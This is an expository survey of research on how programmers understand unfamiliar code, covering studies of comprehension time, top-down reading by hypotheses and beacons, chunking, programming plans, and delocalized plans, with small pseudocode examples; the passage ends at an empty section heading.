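# How programmers understand large unfamiliar codebases

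## What program comprehension is and how researchers study it

Program comprehension is the process of understanding existing code, and also the name of the field that studies this process. Researchers in the field borrow their methods largely from psychology and have run experiments on programmers since the 1970s. The practical reason for this research is that programmers mostly work on existing software, fixing faults, adding features and moving it to new machines, and often somebody else wrote it. Rugaber (1995), in *Program Comprehension*, cites estimates that 50% to 75% of the time and resources in software development go to maintaining existing systems, and that the largest part of this goes to understanding them.

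### The parts of a codebase

Source code is the text that programmers write in a programming language and a computer translates and runs. A system's codebase is all of its source code, often spread over thousands of files. The basic unit is the function, a named piece of code that takes some inputs, does one job and usually returns a result. A function calls another function to have it do part of the work. In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson build a hierarchy above the function. A class groups functions with the data they share, and a package groups classes that together provide one service. A subsystem is a part that engineers can install separately, such as the server behind a phone app, and the system is the whole thing.

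Dependencies connect code across different parts of the hierarchy. One piece of code depends on another if it cannot work without the other, so changing the second can break the first, even when the two are far apart and have different authors.

A maintenance task is a change to existing software, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature. *Measuring Program Comprehension*, by Xia, Bao and colleagues, describes a real one in code that dealt with stock exchanges in several countries. A general class called StockExchange held what the exchanges had in common, and separate classes adapted it for China, the United States, India and Singapore. A function in one of these classes was faulty. The code that used the exchanges gave little help in finding it, because another layer of code hid the choice of country. Before any repair, the developer read the function in the general class and then each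 country's version of it to find the fault.

While reading code, developers build a mental model of what the program does and how it does it. Rugaber treats this model as their current understanding, which they constantly revise. It can have large gaps and still be good enough for the change they need to make.

### Why code is hard to understand

Rugaber explains the difficulty by five gaps that a reader has to bridge.

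The first lies between the application domain, the part of the world that the program serves, and the program itself. Code for a stock exchange solves a problem in trading, but it contains only hints of that problem, in variable names and programmers' comments. These hints are informal and tend to be out of date, so the reader has to know something about trading as well as programming.

Another gap is between the machine and an abstract description of what it does. A program controls the values of millions of bits, and the reader must decide which few details matter. This is harder than summarising a text paragraph by paragraph, because one stretch of code may serve several purposes at once, usually without a comment to indicate this.

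Programs also decay as years of fixes, additions and moves to new machines wear down the coherent structure their designers started with. Xia and colleagues found a class for sending email that several developers had extended in turn. It contained variables called user_name, UserName, userName and User_Name, some global and some local, and a developer had to trace them back repeatedly to work out what each one meant.

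The fourth gap is between programs, which follow strict, nested rules, and human thought, which, as far as anyone understands it, works by association. A reader notices a pattern and is reminded of something. Readers also group details into larger units while refining a general idea of the program's purpose until it matches the details. Rugaber's fifth gap is the difficulty of coordinating these two processes.

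Rugaber's account is an analysis rather than an experimental finding, but some field data fit it. Xia and colleagues replayed 200 sessions in which professionals had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension, and looked for causes. Missing or insufficient comments played a part in 46% of the sessions, missing or unclear documents in 40%, and meaningless names in 38%. Comments, documents and names are the hints that programmers need to bridge Rugaber's first gap.

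### How much working time comprehension takes

Rugaber cites an early estimate by Fjeldstad and Hamlen that comprehension took 47% of the time programmers spent on enhancements and 62% of the time they spent on corrections. Xia and colleagues regard such early figures as anecdotal and set out to measure the share directly.

Researchers installed a recording program on the computers of developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks. Their analysis covers 78 professionals, seven projects of 300,000 to 11 million lines of code, and 3,148 working hours. The program logged mouse and keyboard activity and the window it took place in. It split this record wherever the developer paused for more than a second, then sorted the pieces into navigation, editing and comprehension. The researchers counted the pauses as comprehension, up to a limit of five minutes, because they assumed that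 a developer who isn't using the mouse or keyboard is reading or thinking.

On this measure the developers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation (browsing and searching), 5% on editing and 13% on other things. Only about 20 of the 58 percentage points fell inside the development environment, the program in which developers write, search and run code. Web browsers accounted for 27 points and document editors for 10. Experience made a large difference: developers with less than three years in the profession spent 66% of their time on comprehension, those with more than five years 44%. In the three projects already in maintenance the share ran from 56% to 64%, and in the four still under development from 52% to 59%. (The paper also prints an average for each group, but the same two averages appear in its comparison of programming languages, where the groups are different,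 so the figures per project are safer.)

The often-quoted figure that developers spend 70% of their time understanding code comes from *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, by Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, whose method Xia and colleagues adapted. The study recorded 18 developers for about 200 hours in Pharo, a development environment for the language Smalltalk. Eleven of the 18 were students, and one developer supplied more than half of the sessions. About 65 of the 70 percentage points are pauses longer than a second, and Minelli and colleagues concede that the programmer may have been checking a phone during some of them.

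The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Fjeldstad and Hamlen's percentages are shares of particular maintenance tasks, not of the working day. Minelli and colleagues recorded only what happened inside the development environment, so they counted reading a web page as time away. The treatment of navigation matters even more. If finding the code is considered part of understanding it, the two figures from Xia and colleagues add up to 82%. Their estimate also depends on the length of the pause, and comprehension fell from 61% to 53% when they raised the threshold from half a second to a second and a half.

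"More than half" is a fair summary for the professionals in the larger study, but the data don't support a more precise figure. Two developers reviewed screen videos of their own work, and their labels agreed closely with the program's, which is some evidence that the program sorts activities correctly. The figures measure time spent trying to understand code, including time when the developer doesn't succeed.

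### The kinds of evidence

One way researchers find out what happens during that time is the think-aloud study, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work, and the researchers record, transcribe and analyse the talk. Siegmund, in a survey also titled *Program Comprehension*, cites Shaft and Vessey, who found that programmers state hypotheses about a program when they know its domain, and draw inferences from the code when they do not. Few other methods show the order of a reader's guesses as closely. However, transcription is tedious, which discourages large samples, and Xia and colleagues object that talking in front of observers may change how developers behave.

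Controlled experiments vary one thing and hold the rest steady, so they can show causes. In a study by Hofmeister and colleagues, professional developers searched for defects in short pieces of code in which the names were full words, abbreviations or single letters, and they were fastest with full words. Siegmund describes an experiment by Hanenberg on type systems, the rules by which a language checks what kind of data each operation receives. To isolate their effect, Hanenberg created two versions of a new programming language and a new, very bare development environment. This controlled for confounding factors, but it left open what the result means for real languages and tools.

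Every study design involves this trade-off. Siegmund and a colleague found 39 factors that could distort a comprehension experiment, including experience, motivation and familiarity with the tools. If each factor had two levels, testing every combination with five people each would require about 2.7 trillion participants. Experimenters also need a comprehension proxy, which is an observable measure of understanding, such as answer time. Determining how far such proxies can be trusted is a separate problem.

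Eye trackers record where a reader looks and for how long. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates active brain regions by tracking changes in blood oxygen, and electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals at the scalp. Siegmund and colleagues used fMRI to show that reading code activates several areas involved in processing language. Researchers can use these methods to study attention and effort, but not to determine whether the reader's conclusion about the code was correct. Some of the methods also require code that fits on one screen.

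Unlike experiments, field studies such as that of Xia and colleagues involve real systems, tasks and deadlines, but they hold nothing constant. Senior developers in that study spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension, perhaps because they understand code faster or because they do different work. One senior developer who was shown the result disagreed with it altogether, saying that in their experience code review and design demand more comprehension from senior people.

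The last kind of evidence comes from the records that projects leave behind. A change history shows who changed which lines and when, over many years. Researchers can also study the code itself. In *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, Chin and Holmes (2026) analysed 604,000 methods (functions that belong to a class) from 49 large projects. They argue that someone must have understood this code, because developers wrote, reviewed and evolved it. That is plausible, but nobody observed the understanding. Mining records lets researchers work at a large scale without questioning developers, but they have to infer what the developers were thinking.

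### Snippets and systems

The field's main weakness is that most of its experiments use small pieces of code. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019. The median study had 34 participants. In 54% of the studies all the participants were students, and in under 10% all were professionals. In 38 studies the researchers wrote the code samples themselves, while three used proprietary code from industry. Only eight studies set a task that involved maintaining code, and three of those only asked participants to fill in gaps. However, the sample leans towards short code because Wyrich and colleagues included only studies in which people had to work out the purpose of specific lines.

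The code samples in the earlier studies that Chin and Holmes list are much shorter than large codebases. Buse and Weimer used snippets of 4 to 11 lines, Börstler and colleagues 22 to 54, and Scalabrino and colleagues 30 to 70. The longest sample with a stated length had 252 lines. The projects in the field study by Xia and colleagues ranged from 300,000 to 11 million lines, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions. At one line per second, reading a 70-line snippet would take a little over a minute, while reading 11 million lines would take about a year and a half of full-time work, even without pauses to think.

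Snippets are practical because an experiment has to end before its participants tire, and a short sample is easier to control. But the results do not carry over well, even to similar settings. A later analysis of Buse and Weimer's data found that their model of readability did not generalise well to snippets of more than seven lines. Börstler and colleagues found that comments made code seem more readable without improving comprehension; a replication found the reverse. Students and professionals also performed differently in the studies by Scalabrino and colleagues, where professionals took longer and understood more.

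An expert can follow every path through an ordinary function and predict its output, but nobody can do this for an entire large system. Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers, and concluded that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code. It involves understanding the main parts, the connections and flows between them, and the reasons for the design, much of which the code does not record. Von Mayrhauser and Vans, who observed professionals working on large systems in the 1990s, instead assumed a continuum between understanding snippets and understanding systems. If Levy and Feitelson are right, snippet experiments alone cannot explain how people understand a large codebase. Eleven interviews are weak evidence for such a strong claim, but experiments on short samples cannot refute it, because their participants never work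 with a whole system.

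## Top-down reading by hypotheses and beacons

In top-down reading, a programmer who cannot go through a program line by line guesses what it does, then looks for code that confirms or refutes the guess. The main theorist of this approach is Ruven Brooks, who described it in papers from 1978 and 1983. *Reading Computer Programs* (Deimel and Naveda, 1990) points out that Brooks argued mainly from analysis. Other researchers did most of the experiments later.

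### Brooks's theory

Brooks starts with how programmers write a program. They restate a real-world problem in several steps until it is code. Each step belongs to a knowledge domain, which is a set of objects with their properties, relations and operations. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, use the example of a program that keeps a company's stock at the right level. The objects in the first domain are goods, which have a size, a cost and a quantity. The accounting domain adds the rule that the cost of holding goods includes overheads such as storage. In the mathematical domain, this rule becomes a formula, which is then computed with the variables and statements of the programming language.

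The code contains only the last of these steps. For Brooks, understanding a program means reconstructing the earlier domains and the links between neighbouring ones. Someone can therefore know what every statement does and still not know that the program calculates the value of stock. For the same reason, Brooks rejected Kernighan and Plauger's well-known maxim that the only reliable documentation of a program is its code. Code may give little indication of what its inputs and outputs represent, and it leaves out the assumptions behind the design.

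Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, describes step by step how a reader reconstructs what a program does. The reader forms a primary hypothesis, a rough guess at what the whole program does, as soon as any information is available, often just the program's name. If they guess that the program produces invoices and they know about invoicing, they will expect it to read orders, look up prices, add up totals and print the result. These expectations are subsidiary hypotheses, and each leads to more specific ones. The reader follows one branch to the bottom before starting another, and the task affects which branch comes first. Someone fixing the layout of the printed invoice has no reason to find out how the program calculates prices.

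A branch ends when the hypothesis is about something that would be visible in the code. The reader then scans the code for it. If the evidence is there, the reader binds the hypothesis to particular lines, treating those lines as explained, and returns to a hypothesis that is still open. Understanding is complete when every hypothesis is bound to code and every piece of code has exactly one explanation.

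Von Mayrhauser and Vans list three ways a hypothesis can fail. The reader may find no code for it, may find code that fits several hypotheses, or may be left with code that no hypothesis explains. The reader can then either adopt a different hypothesis or reinterpret the code. Tiemens expects readers mostly to reinterpret the code, because people can rarely think of many hypotheses to explain the same behaviour. If a program prints numbers in ascending order, a reader who fails to find a sort will probably still believe that the program sorts them, although it may have received them in order.

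### A worked example of a beacon

The signs that a reader scans for are beacons. A beacon is a familiar feature of code, such as a name or a typical operation, that suggests what the code does. The standard example is the swap in a sort. Suppose that a program lists a shop's customers in order of how much they owe. The reader expects to find a sort somewhere, and a simple one looks like this:

```
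for i = 1 to n - 1
    for j = 1 to n - i
        if a[j] > a[j + 1]
            temp = a[j]
            a[j] = a[j + 1]
            a[j + 1] = temp
```

Here a is the list of amounts and n is its length. The two lines that start with "for" are loops, which repeat the lines indented below them. The inner loop compares each amount with its neighbour. If the two are in the wrong order, the last three lines swap them, using temp to hold one amount while the other takes its place. The outer loop repeats this process until the list is in order. Experienced programmers see a comparison and a swap inside two nested loops and conclude that the code sorts, without needing to trace the values on paper.

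A swap makes a sort only probable, because, as Tiemens notes, programs also swap values for other reasons, such as undoing an operation. A loop that works inwards from both ends of a list, swapping items without comparing them, reverses the list. Beacons therefore differ in strength, and readers also notice strong ones that they weren't looking for. Someone who passes a sort while searching for something else will be inclined to hypothesize about sorting later. Experts sometimes remember seeing a sort but not which kind.

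### Experiments on beacons

In the 1980s Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether experts pick out beacon lines. Programmers studied a program briefly and then recalled what they could, on the assumption that people best remember the parts that matter for understanding. Tiemens reports the results, though not the number of participants. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the other lines, while novices recalled 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others.

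The experts' figures match what Brooks's theory predicts. The reversal among novices probably has little to do with beacons. Some of the other lines were easy, containing only the word "begin" or "end". Novices also tended to recall the program from the top, and many of the beacons were deep inside it. The difference between the novices' two figures was also not statistically significant. A more serious problem is that researchers had chosen the beacon lines by intuition, as Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck later acknowledged in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (2002).

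Crosby and colleagues tried instead to identify beacons from what programmers do. Their three experiments all used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. In the first experiment, 45 students and academics saw single lines of code and rated how likely each was to come from a binary search. The function's first line, which contains the word binarysearch, got the highest rating. Lines that calculate the middle position and move the limits of the search got higher ratings when their variables were named mid, high and low than when they were named with single letters. Advanced programmers rated the single-letter versions lower than intermediate programmers did, perhaps because they knew that many other programs average two numbers. Crosby and colleagues conclude that novices hardly distinguish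 between lines. However, there was no significant interaction between expertise and line, so this experiment is weak evidence that the groups rely on different lines.

In the second experiment, 30 programmers, half intermediate and half advanced, had to say which of three programs a line came from. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 63% and 66%, but the advanced group was faster. Both groups did best on the two lines that contain the word binarysearch, which are the first line and the line that returns the result. The most effective beacon here was therefore a name rather than an operation like the swap.

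The third experiment tracked the eyes of 19 people, nine of whom had only one semester of programming experience. Relative to the length of the text, the experienced group looked most at complex statements, while the novices spread their attention more evenly. Crosby and colleagues take this to mean that complex statements are beacons. But they had used an unusual version of binary search, and the statement that made it unusual was one of the places that held the experienced readers' attention. A long look may mean that someone has recognised something important, or that they are struggling to work it out. The same doubt applies to *Beacons and Novice Programming Comprehension* (Noone and Mooney, 2019), which tracked the eyes of 24 experienced undergraduates on ten short Java programs. One of its criteria for a possible beacon was that most of the people who answered correctly had spent much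 of their time on that part of the code.

### Names as beacons

Brooks included names among the clues. A reader who sees a variable called DISTTBL may guess that it holds a table of distances between places, then check whether the code uses it that way. Names are also by far the most common clue. They make up about two thirds of the characters in the code of large open-source projects, according to figures cited in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017).

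Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues asked over 100 programmers to describe twelve functions in which the names were full words, abbreviations or single letters. Words and abbreviations seemed to help more than single letters, but naming style made a significant difference for only three functions.

In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend* (2018), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt timed 72 professional C# developers, with a median of 14 years of programming experience, as they looked for faults in code. Each function was 15 lines long, was written for the experiment and contained one fault. To find a semantic fault, such as a login function that compares the password with the user name, a reader has to know what the code is supposed to do. Developers found these faults 19% faster on average when identifiers were full words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. There was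 no significant difference between abbreviations and single letters.

This fits Brooks's theory, but names could also save time by helping memory, even if readers form no hypotheses. A reader who forgets what a variable stands for can look at its name again if it is called "customer", but has to work it out from the code if it is called "a". The researchers also excluded people who had not found a fault after three attempts, so the times cannot show how often a name misleads readers.

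*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* describes a similar experiment with 88 Java developers, who found semantic errors about 14% faster when the names were longer and more descriptive. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which people can find without understanding the code in depth. This is good evidence that descriptive names help people understand code, because names that only made the text easier to scan should have helped with both kinds of error.

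Siegmund and colleagues used fMRI to study how beacons affect brain activity. They scanned 11 participants, a very small sample, as they read code with and without beacons. Brain areas were less active when participants could rely on beacons, which the researchers interpret as easier comprehension.

### When a name misleads the reader

Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from widely used Java libraries and asked what each one did. They hid the methods' names. For each method, some participants saw the original variable names from the start. The others saw single letters first and, after trying to explain the code, were shown the original names in two stages.

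The original names clearly helped with three of the methods. One finds the first place in a text where any of several search terms occurs. Participants with the original names explained it in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who started with letters instead of names took 12.5 to 22. Another reverses part of a list but leaves out the final position, and only a "- 1" in the code indicates this omission. Everyone who had started with letters missed the significance of the "- 1" until they saw the name endIndexExclusive.

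The names made two other methods harder to understand. One, replaceChars, takes a text and two sets of characters, and replaces each character in the first set with its counterpart in the second. Given "ab" and "xy", it turns every a into x and every b into y. Four participants saw the variable names searchChars and replaceChars from the start, and three of them soon decided that the method replaces one whole string with another. Only one of the three corrected this answer after reading further. All the participants who started with letters in place of the names got it right. They had also seen some of the real names before answering, so they probably avoided the mistake because they had examined the operations first.

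The other method with harmful names shortens a text by cutting out its middle. One of its variables had a name that meant "target string" but held a number. One participant who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who started with letters in place of the names succeeded.

With only a handful of people per method, these results cannot show how often names mislead. But Avidan and Feitelson were not looking for bad names when they chose the six methods, and three had them. Von Mayrhauser and Vans write that experts discard doubtful hypotheses much more quickly than novices do, but experience did not reliably protect these participants, who had between 3 and 20 years of work experience.

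Brooks's theory can account for these mistakes. The readers had a hypothesis, found a name that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking. If they had explained every line, as Brooks's definition of complete understanding requires, they would have noticed that replaceChars deals with single characters. But that takes time, and people who have a change to make often don't do it. In a large codebase they can't. The professionals whom Koenemann and Robertson observed read only the code they considered relevant. Letovsky and Soloway (1986) saw the consequences of partial reading in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, a study of six professionals modifying a program of about 250 lines. Readers inferred the purpose of a piece of code from whatever was near it, and were often wrong when the rest of the explanation was somewhere else.

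### The order in which people read

If readers test hypotheses, they should go straight to the places where they expect a beacon and skip much of the rest. Readers with no expectations have less reason to read the code out of order. Researchers can compare these two reading patterns with eye trackers, but the results are hard to interpret.

In an early study summarised by Deimel and Naveda, Crosby and Stelovsky recorded 19 programmers reading a binary search. These were apparently the same 19 people as in the third experiment by Crosby and colleagues. The study found no major systematic difference in strategy between novices and experts, although people varied a good deal in how often they went over the text and how much attention they gave to comments. Busjahn and colleagues later compared 14 novices with six experts. The novices read short Java programs less linearly (left to right and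 top to bottom) than ordinary prose, and the experts read the programs less linearly still. Sharif and Crosby (2014) followed one novice for three months and found that the novice at one point read a program twice from beginning to end.

The comparison by Busjahn and colleagues is consistent with Brooks's theory, but jumping around in code doesn't prove that the reader has a hypothesis. A computer doesn't execute a program's lines in the order they appear, so a reader who traces the execution will also jump. Jumping can also be a sign of difficulty. The 88 Java developers changed direction less often and found faults faster when the names were descriptive. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the reader was thinking, which eye movements alone do not reveal.

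### What the reader has to know already

Top-down reading depends on what the reader already knows. According to Tiemens's account of the theory, knowledge of the application domain determines how good the reader's first and most general hypotheses are, and knowledge of programming helps the reader find beacons and match hypotheses to lines of code.

Shaft and Vessey (1995), in *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge*, tested this in a think-aloud study of 24 professional programmers, who each worked on programs from familiar and unfamiliar domains. They read in a more top-down way when they knew the domain, and in a more bottom-up way, starting from the statements, when they did not. Brooks's theory therefore describes how people read under favourable conditions. Shaft and Vessey (1998) qualified the finding in a second paper. Only certain programmers changed their way of reading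 with the domain, so familiarity seems to make top-down reading possible but does not ensure it.

Brooks acknowledged that people also read bottom-up, but dismissed this as less powerful. Deimel and Naveda consider the insistence on top-down reading the weakest part of his theory. They cite Linger, Mills and Witt, who argue that readers generally have to approach poorly documented code from the bottom up, because they can hardly form a hypothesis about a section before examining it in detail. Von Mayrhauser and Vans describe a theoretical case in which a programmer could read new code entirely top-down, but only after mastering other code that did the same job and had exactly the same structure. People who take over an unfamiliar codebase rarely have that preparation, so they have to start from the statements wherever they don't know what to expect.

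## Bottom-up reading by chunks and programming plans

In bottom-up reading, programmers group statements into larger meaningful units, because even a program of a few dozen lines contains more detail than anyone can keep in mind at once. Researchers agree that readers form such units but disagree about what the units are.

### Chunking

In *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (1979), Shneiderman and Mayer based their model on the psychology of memory. What a programmer reads enters short-term memory, which the psychologist George Miller estimated holds only about seven items. It then passes to working memory, which keeps information somewhat longer. There the programmer combines it with knowledge from long-term memory, which has no fixed limit.

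The model divides long-term knowledge of programming into two kinds. Syntactic knowledge covers the details of a particular language, such as where a semicolon goes. These details are arbitrary, so programmers learn them by rote, forget them easily and mix them up between languages. Students who moved from Fortran to Pascal often left out the colon in Pascal's assignment sign. Semantic knowledge consists of concepts that do not depend on the language, from what an assignment does to how to sort a list or handle airline reservations. It is harder to acquire but carries over to other languages, so a second programming language is usually much easier to learn than the first.

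Readers use their syntactic knowledge to turn the text into what Shneiderman and Mayer call internal semantics, a layered representation of what the program does. They build this representation by chunking. A chunk is a group of statements that a reader remembers and reasons about as one unit. The following program, adapted from an example by Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, reads numbers until it reaches 99999, which marks the end of the list:

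```
1  sum = 0
2  count = 0
3  repeat
4      read num
5      if num <> 99999
6          sum = sum + num
7          count = count + 1
8  until num = 99999
9  average = sum / count
```

The sign "<>" means "is not equal to". At the first level of chunking, lines 1 and 2 become "start at zero", lines 3 to 8 become "add up and count the numbers before the end marker", and line 9 becomes "divide the sum by the count". At the second level, the reader combines these chunks into "find the average of the numbers". The reader can now remember the nine lines as a single item, which leaves room in short-term memory. That item can also become part of a larger chunk, such as a monthly sales report.

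Shneiderman and Mayer point out that a reader may understand what a program does without understanding all its details, or understand the details without recognising the overall pattern.

Shneiderman and Mayer expected chunking to work best when readers can tell what a group of statements does from those statements alone. In one experiment, 30 students of a low-level language took a comprehension test on one of three versions of a program. They averaged 89.5 out of 100 when each part of the program had a clear job, 77.3 when the program was one undivided block, and 67.9 when it was divided arbitrarily. These differences were not statistically significant. When 39 students of a different low-level language took a similar test, the clearly divided version produced the lowest average, 47.8, against 60.8 for the undivided one. Shneiderman and Mayer attribute this to the second group's poor training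 in dividing programs into parts. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the two experiments together do little to support the theory.

### Memory for normal and shuffled programs

The model came from an experiment on memory. Seventy-nine people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, tried to memorise two Fortran programs of about 20 statements each. One program was in its normal order, and the other had its lines shuffled. The non-programmers remembered about equally little of both. The professionals did very well on the normal program but poorly on the shuffled one, so their advantage was not simply a better memory for lines of code.

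Advanced programmers sometimes made mistakes that did not change what the program did, such as swapping statements whose order did not matter or replacing a variable's name with another throughout. Shneiderman and Mayer concluded that these participants had remembered what the program did and then written a new program to do it. The 1979 paper describes the results only in words, so it is hard to judge the size of the difference.

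Another experiment connected memory with the ability to change code. Two groups of 30 students received the same 26-line program with different comments. One group's version began with a five-line comment about the whole program, and the other's had many comments that each described the next line or two. The students with the general comment made better modifications and later recalled more of the program. Chunking predicts this result because a general comment supplies the meaning of a large chunk, while a comment on a single line mostly repeats it.

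However, good recall doesn't prove that a reader has understood a program's purpose. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) cites an experiment by Schmidt that compared recall of meaningful code, code with a proper structure but no meaning, and lines in random order. Programmers recalled more of both kinds of structured code than of the random lines. So professionals may have done badly on the shuffled Fortran program partly because it lacked familiar structures such as loops, whether or not they could work out its purpose.

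### Programming plans and rules of discourse

In the 1980s, Elliot Soloway and other researchers at Yale proposed that experts understand code through programming plans, which are stereotyped pieces of code for common purposes. In the averaging program, lines 1 and 6 belong to a running-total plan, which sets a variable to zero and then adds each new value to it. Lines 2 and 7 belong to a counter plan. Line 5 is a guard that keeps the end marker out of both results. An expert who sees line 6 expects to find a line that sets the sum to zero.

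Plans alone do not determine how a program should look. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, argue that experts also know rules of discourse, the conventions that govern how programmers combine plans into programs. One familiar convention is that a variable's name should match its use. A computer will run a program that breaks such conventions, but a human reader who relies on them may misunderstand it. Here is an unconventional version of the averaging program:

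```
1  sum = -99999
2  count = -1
3  repeat
4      read num
5      sum = sum + num
6      count = count + 1
7  until num = 99999
8  average = sum / count
```

This version produces the same average. It has no guard, so the loop adds the end marker to the sum and counts it as a number. The strange starting values both initialize the variables and cancel these two errors, and the second purpose is far from obvious.

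Soloway and colleagues showed programmers one version or the other with the count's starting value missing, and asked them to fill in the line that most reasonably completed the program. The participants, whom the paper calls advanced, had reached at least the end of their second semester of programming. They were not professionals, and nobody told them what the program was for. Of the 47 who saw the conventional version, 37 correctly wrote that the count started at 0. Only 3 of the 44 who saw the unconventional version correctly wrote -1. (One sentence in the paper has the two versions the wrong way round, but its table and its statistical test agree on these figures.)

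The unconventional version is shorter and has fewer nested parts, so it scores as easier on two standard measures of complexity, the number of lines and a formula by Halstead. Yet it was much harder for these readers. Familiarity evidently affects difficulty in a way these measures don't capture.

The test probably exaggerates how hard the unconventional program is to understand in practice. Someone reading the complete program would see "count = -1", find it odd and perhaps look for a reason. The participants had to supply this line themselves, and those who expected an ordinary counter had little reason to think of it. The low score is good evidence that readers rely on such expectations, but it does not mean that 93% of them would fail to understand the complete program.

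Soloway and Ehrlich used a similar method with novice, intermediate and advanced programmers, and concluded that experts use both plans and rules of discourse. If so, unconventional code removes much of an expert's advantage, because the expert can no longer predict one line from another and has to trace the values as a novice would. The professionals who remembered so little of the shuffled Fortran program had lost the same advantage. Even so, according to Pennington's summary of the Yale experiments, experts, unlike novices, could work out which plan applied when the code contained conflicting clues.

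### The program model and the situation model

A reader can divide the averaging program into chunks by control flow (the order in which statements run) or by plan. Grouping by control flow puts lines 1 and 2 together because both come before the loop. Grouping by plan puts line 1 with line 6 because together they produce the total. Pennington tested which grouping better matches how programmers remember code.

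Her first study involved 80 professional programmers with an average of about ten years' professional experience. Half worked mainly in Fortran and half mainly in COBOL, a language common in business. Each programmer studied eight 15-line excerpts from real programs for four and a half minutes each, answered questions about them and then said whether particular lines had appeared in the code.

This recognition test relied on priming, the tendency to recognise an item faster just after seeing another item that is close to it in memory. If programmers group code by control flow, seeing "count = 0" should help them recognise "sum = 0". If they group it by plans, seeing "sum = sum + num" should help more. On average, programmers recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same control-flow unit than after a line from the same plan. The difference was 237 milliseconds among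 the quarter of participants who scored best on comprehension.

The answers to the comprehension questions supported the same conclusion. Programmers made errors on 15% of questions about individual operations, such as whether a variable started at zero, and on 21% of questions about control flow. The error rate rose to 28% for data flow (how values pass from one part of a program to another) and 34% for purpose, such as whether the program computes an average. COBOL programmers had particular trouble with purpose and Fortran programmers with data flow, so the language may affect what readers notice.

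These results count against the idea that experts understand a program from the start by matching it to a large library of plans, but they do not show that programmers lack such a library. Someone may use a plan to predict a missing line but still remember the code in the order it runs. Pennington allows that plans may matter at a later stage. The pieces of code also came without documentation or the rest of their program, which might have revealed their purpose sooner.

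Her second study dealt with these limitations by using a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to design industrial plants. The program tracked how much space cables took up in a building. Forty programmers from the first study took part, 20 for each language, and all had scored in the top or bottom quarter. They studied the program for 45 minutes, wrote a summary and answered questions from memory. They then had 30 minutes to make the program produce an extra file and a list of exceptions, and afterward answered similar questions.

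After the initial study period, programmers made the fewest errors about control flow, slightly more about data flow, and more still about the program's purpose. In their summaries, 57% of statements described procedures and 13% described purposes. After the modification, they did better on data flow and the program's purpose than on control flow, especially if they had been thinking aloud as they worked.

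Pennington explains this change with two mental representations, an idea she took from van Dijk and Kintsch's theory of how people understand texts. The program model, which she called the textbase, represents the code and is organised mainly by control flow. The situation model represents what the code is about. A reader with only a program model of the cable program might know that it reads two files, compares their entries and adds up certain numbers. A reader who also has a situation model would know that these numbers are cable widths and that the program checks whether the cables fit, which makes the purpose of the code easier to understand.

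On this account, the program model forms first because readers need to know what happens in the code before they can explain why. The situation model takes more time and effort. But the study can't separate the effect of time from that of the task, because it had no group that spent the extra 30 minutes reading without making a change. Pennington suspects the task mattered more, since thinking aloud strengthened the shift without giving people more time. She also suggests that readers might build both models at once if they had documentation about the real-world domain. Her finding therefore applies to code with few comments, and the order may be different for someone who already knows the subject.

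In *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), Pennington analysed what participants in the think-aloud half of the second study had said. Those who understood the program best kept translating between the code and the world of cables and buildings, rather than simply moving from one model to the other. After working out a procedure, they asked whether it made sense for cables, and went back to the code if it did not. They also used what they knew about the cables to predict what the code should contain, then checked.

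The poorest comprehenders mostly thought about either the code or the building the program dealt with, but not both. Some followed the code in great detail but rarely asked why it did what it did. Others drew conclusions about the building from a variable name or a single operation, and so made many errors and invented a few fanciful stories. All of them were experienced professionals, so inexperience does not explain the difference. It is less clear whether switching between the code and the building improves understanding or whether people can do it only once they understand a good deal.

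### Delocalized plans

Checking code against its purpose is harder when the relevant lines are far apart, as they are in a delocalized plan. Such plans caused the wrong guesses that Letovsky and Soloway observed in programmers who relied on nearby code.

One of their participants was adding a function to restore deleted records in a database of personnel. He used the existing function for deleting records as a template, and came across this line:

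```
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

According to the documentation, NCHNGE contained the number of changes to the database during the session. The programmer asked himself whether restoring a record counted as a change, guessed that it did, and copied the line.

The line that showed the purpose of the count was in the main part of the program, which he was not looking at. At the end of a session, the program checked NCHNGE and saved the database again if the count wasn't zero. Restoring a record reverses a deletion, so the new function should have subtracted one from the count. With the copied line, a user who deleted a record and then restored it would make the program save the database unnecessarily.

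Programmers made this mistake even though the description of NCHNGE was accurate and some participants remarked that the program's documentation was better than average. The description covered only what the variable contained, not what the program used it for. Letovsky and Soloway recommend documenting both, which they believe would have prevented the error, although they had not yet tested the recommendation.

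Readers can also fail to notice that code is unnecessary. The same program had a line that restored a variable to the value it already had. None of the programmers who studied the program in detail noticed that the line was unnecessary, because noticing it required following the variable from one command to the next. Letovsky and Soloway argue that maintainers tend to assume every line does something essential, so they add new code but seldom remove old code. This makes the program longer and harder for the next person to understand.

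Letovsky and Soloway suggest that programmers are most likely to leave an assumption unchecked when it seems plausible and unimportant and would take a lot of effort to verify. The guess about NCHNGE fits this description, and its consequences were in fact minor.

### Following the code from one method to another

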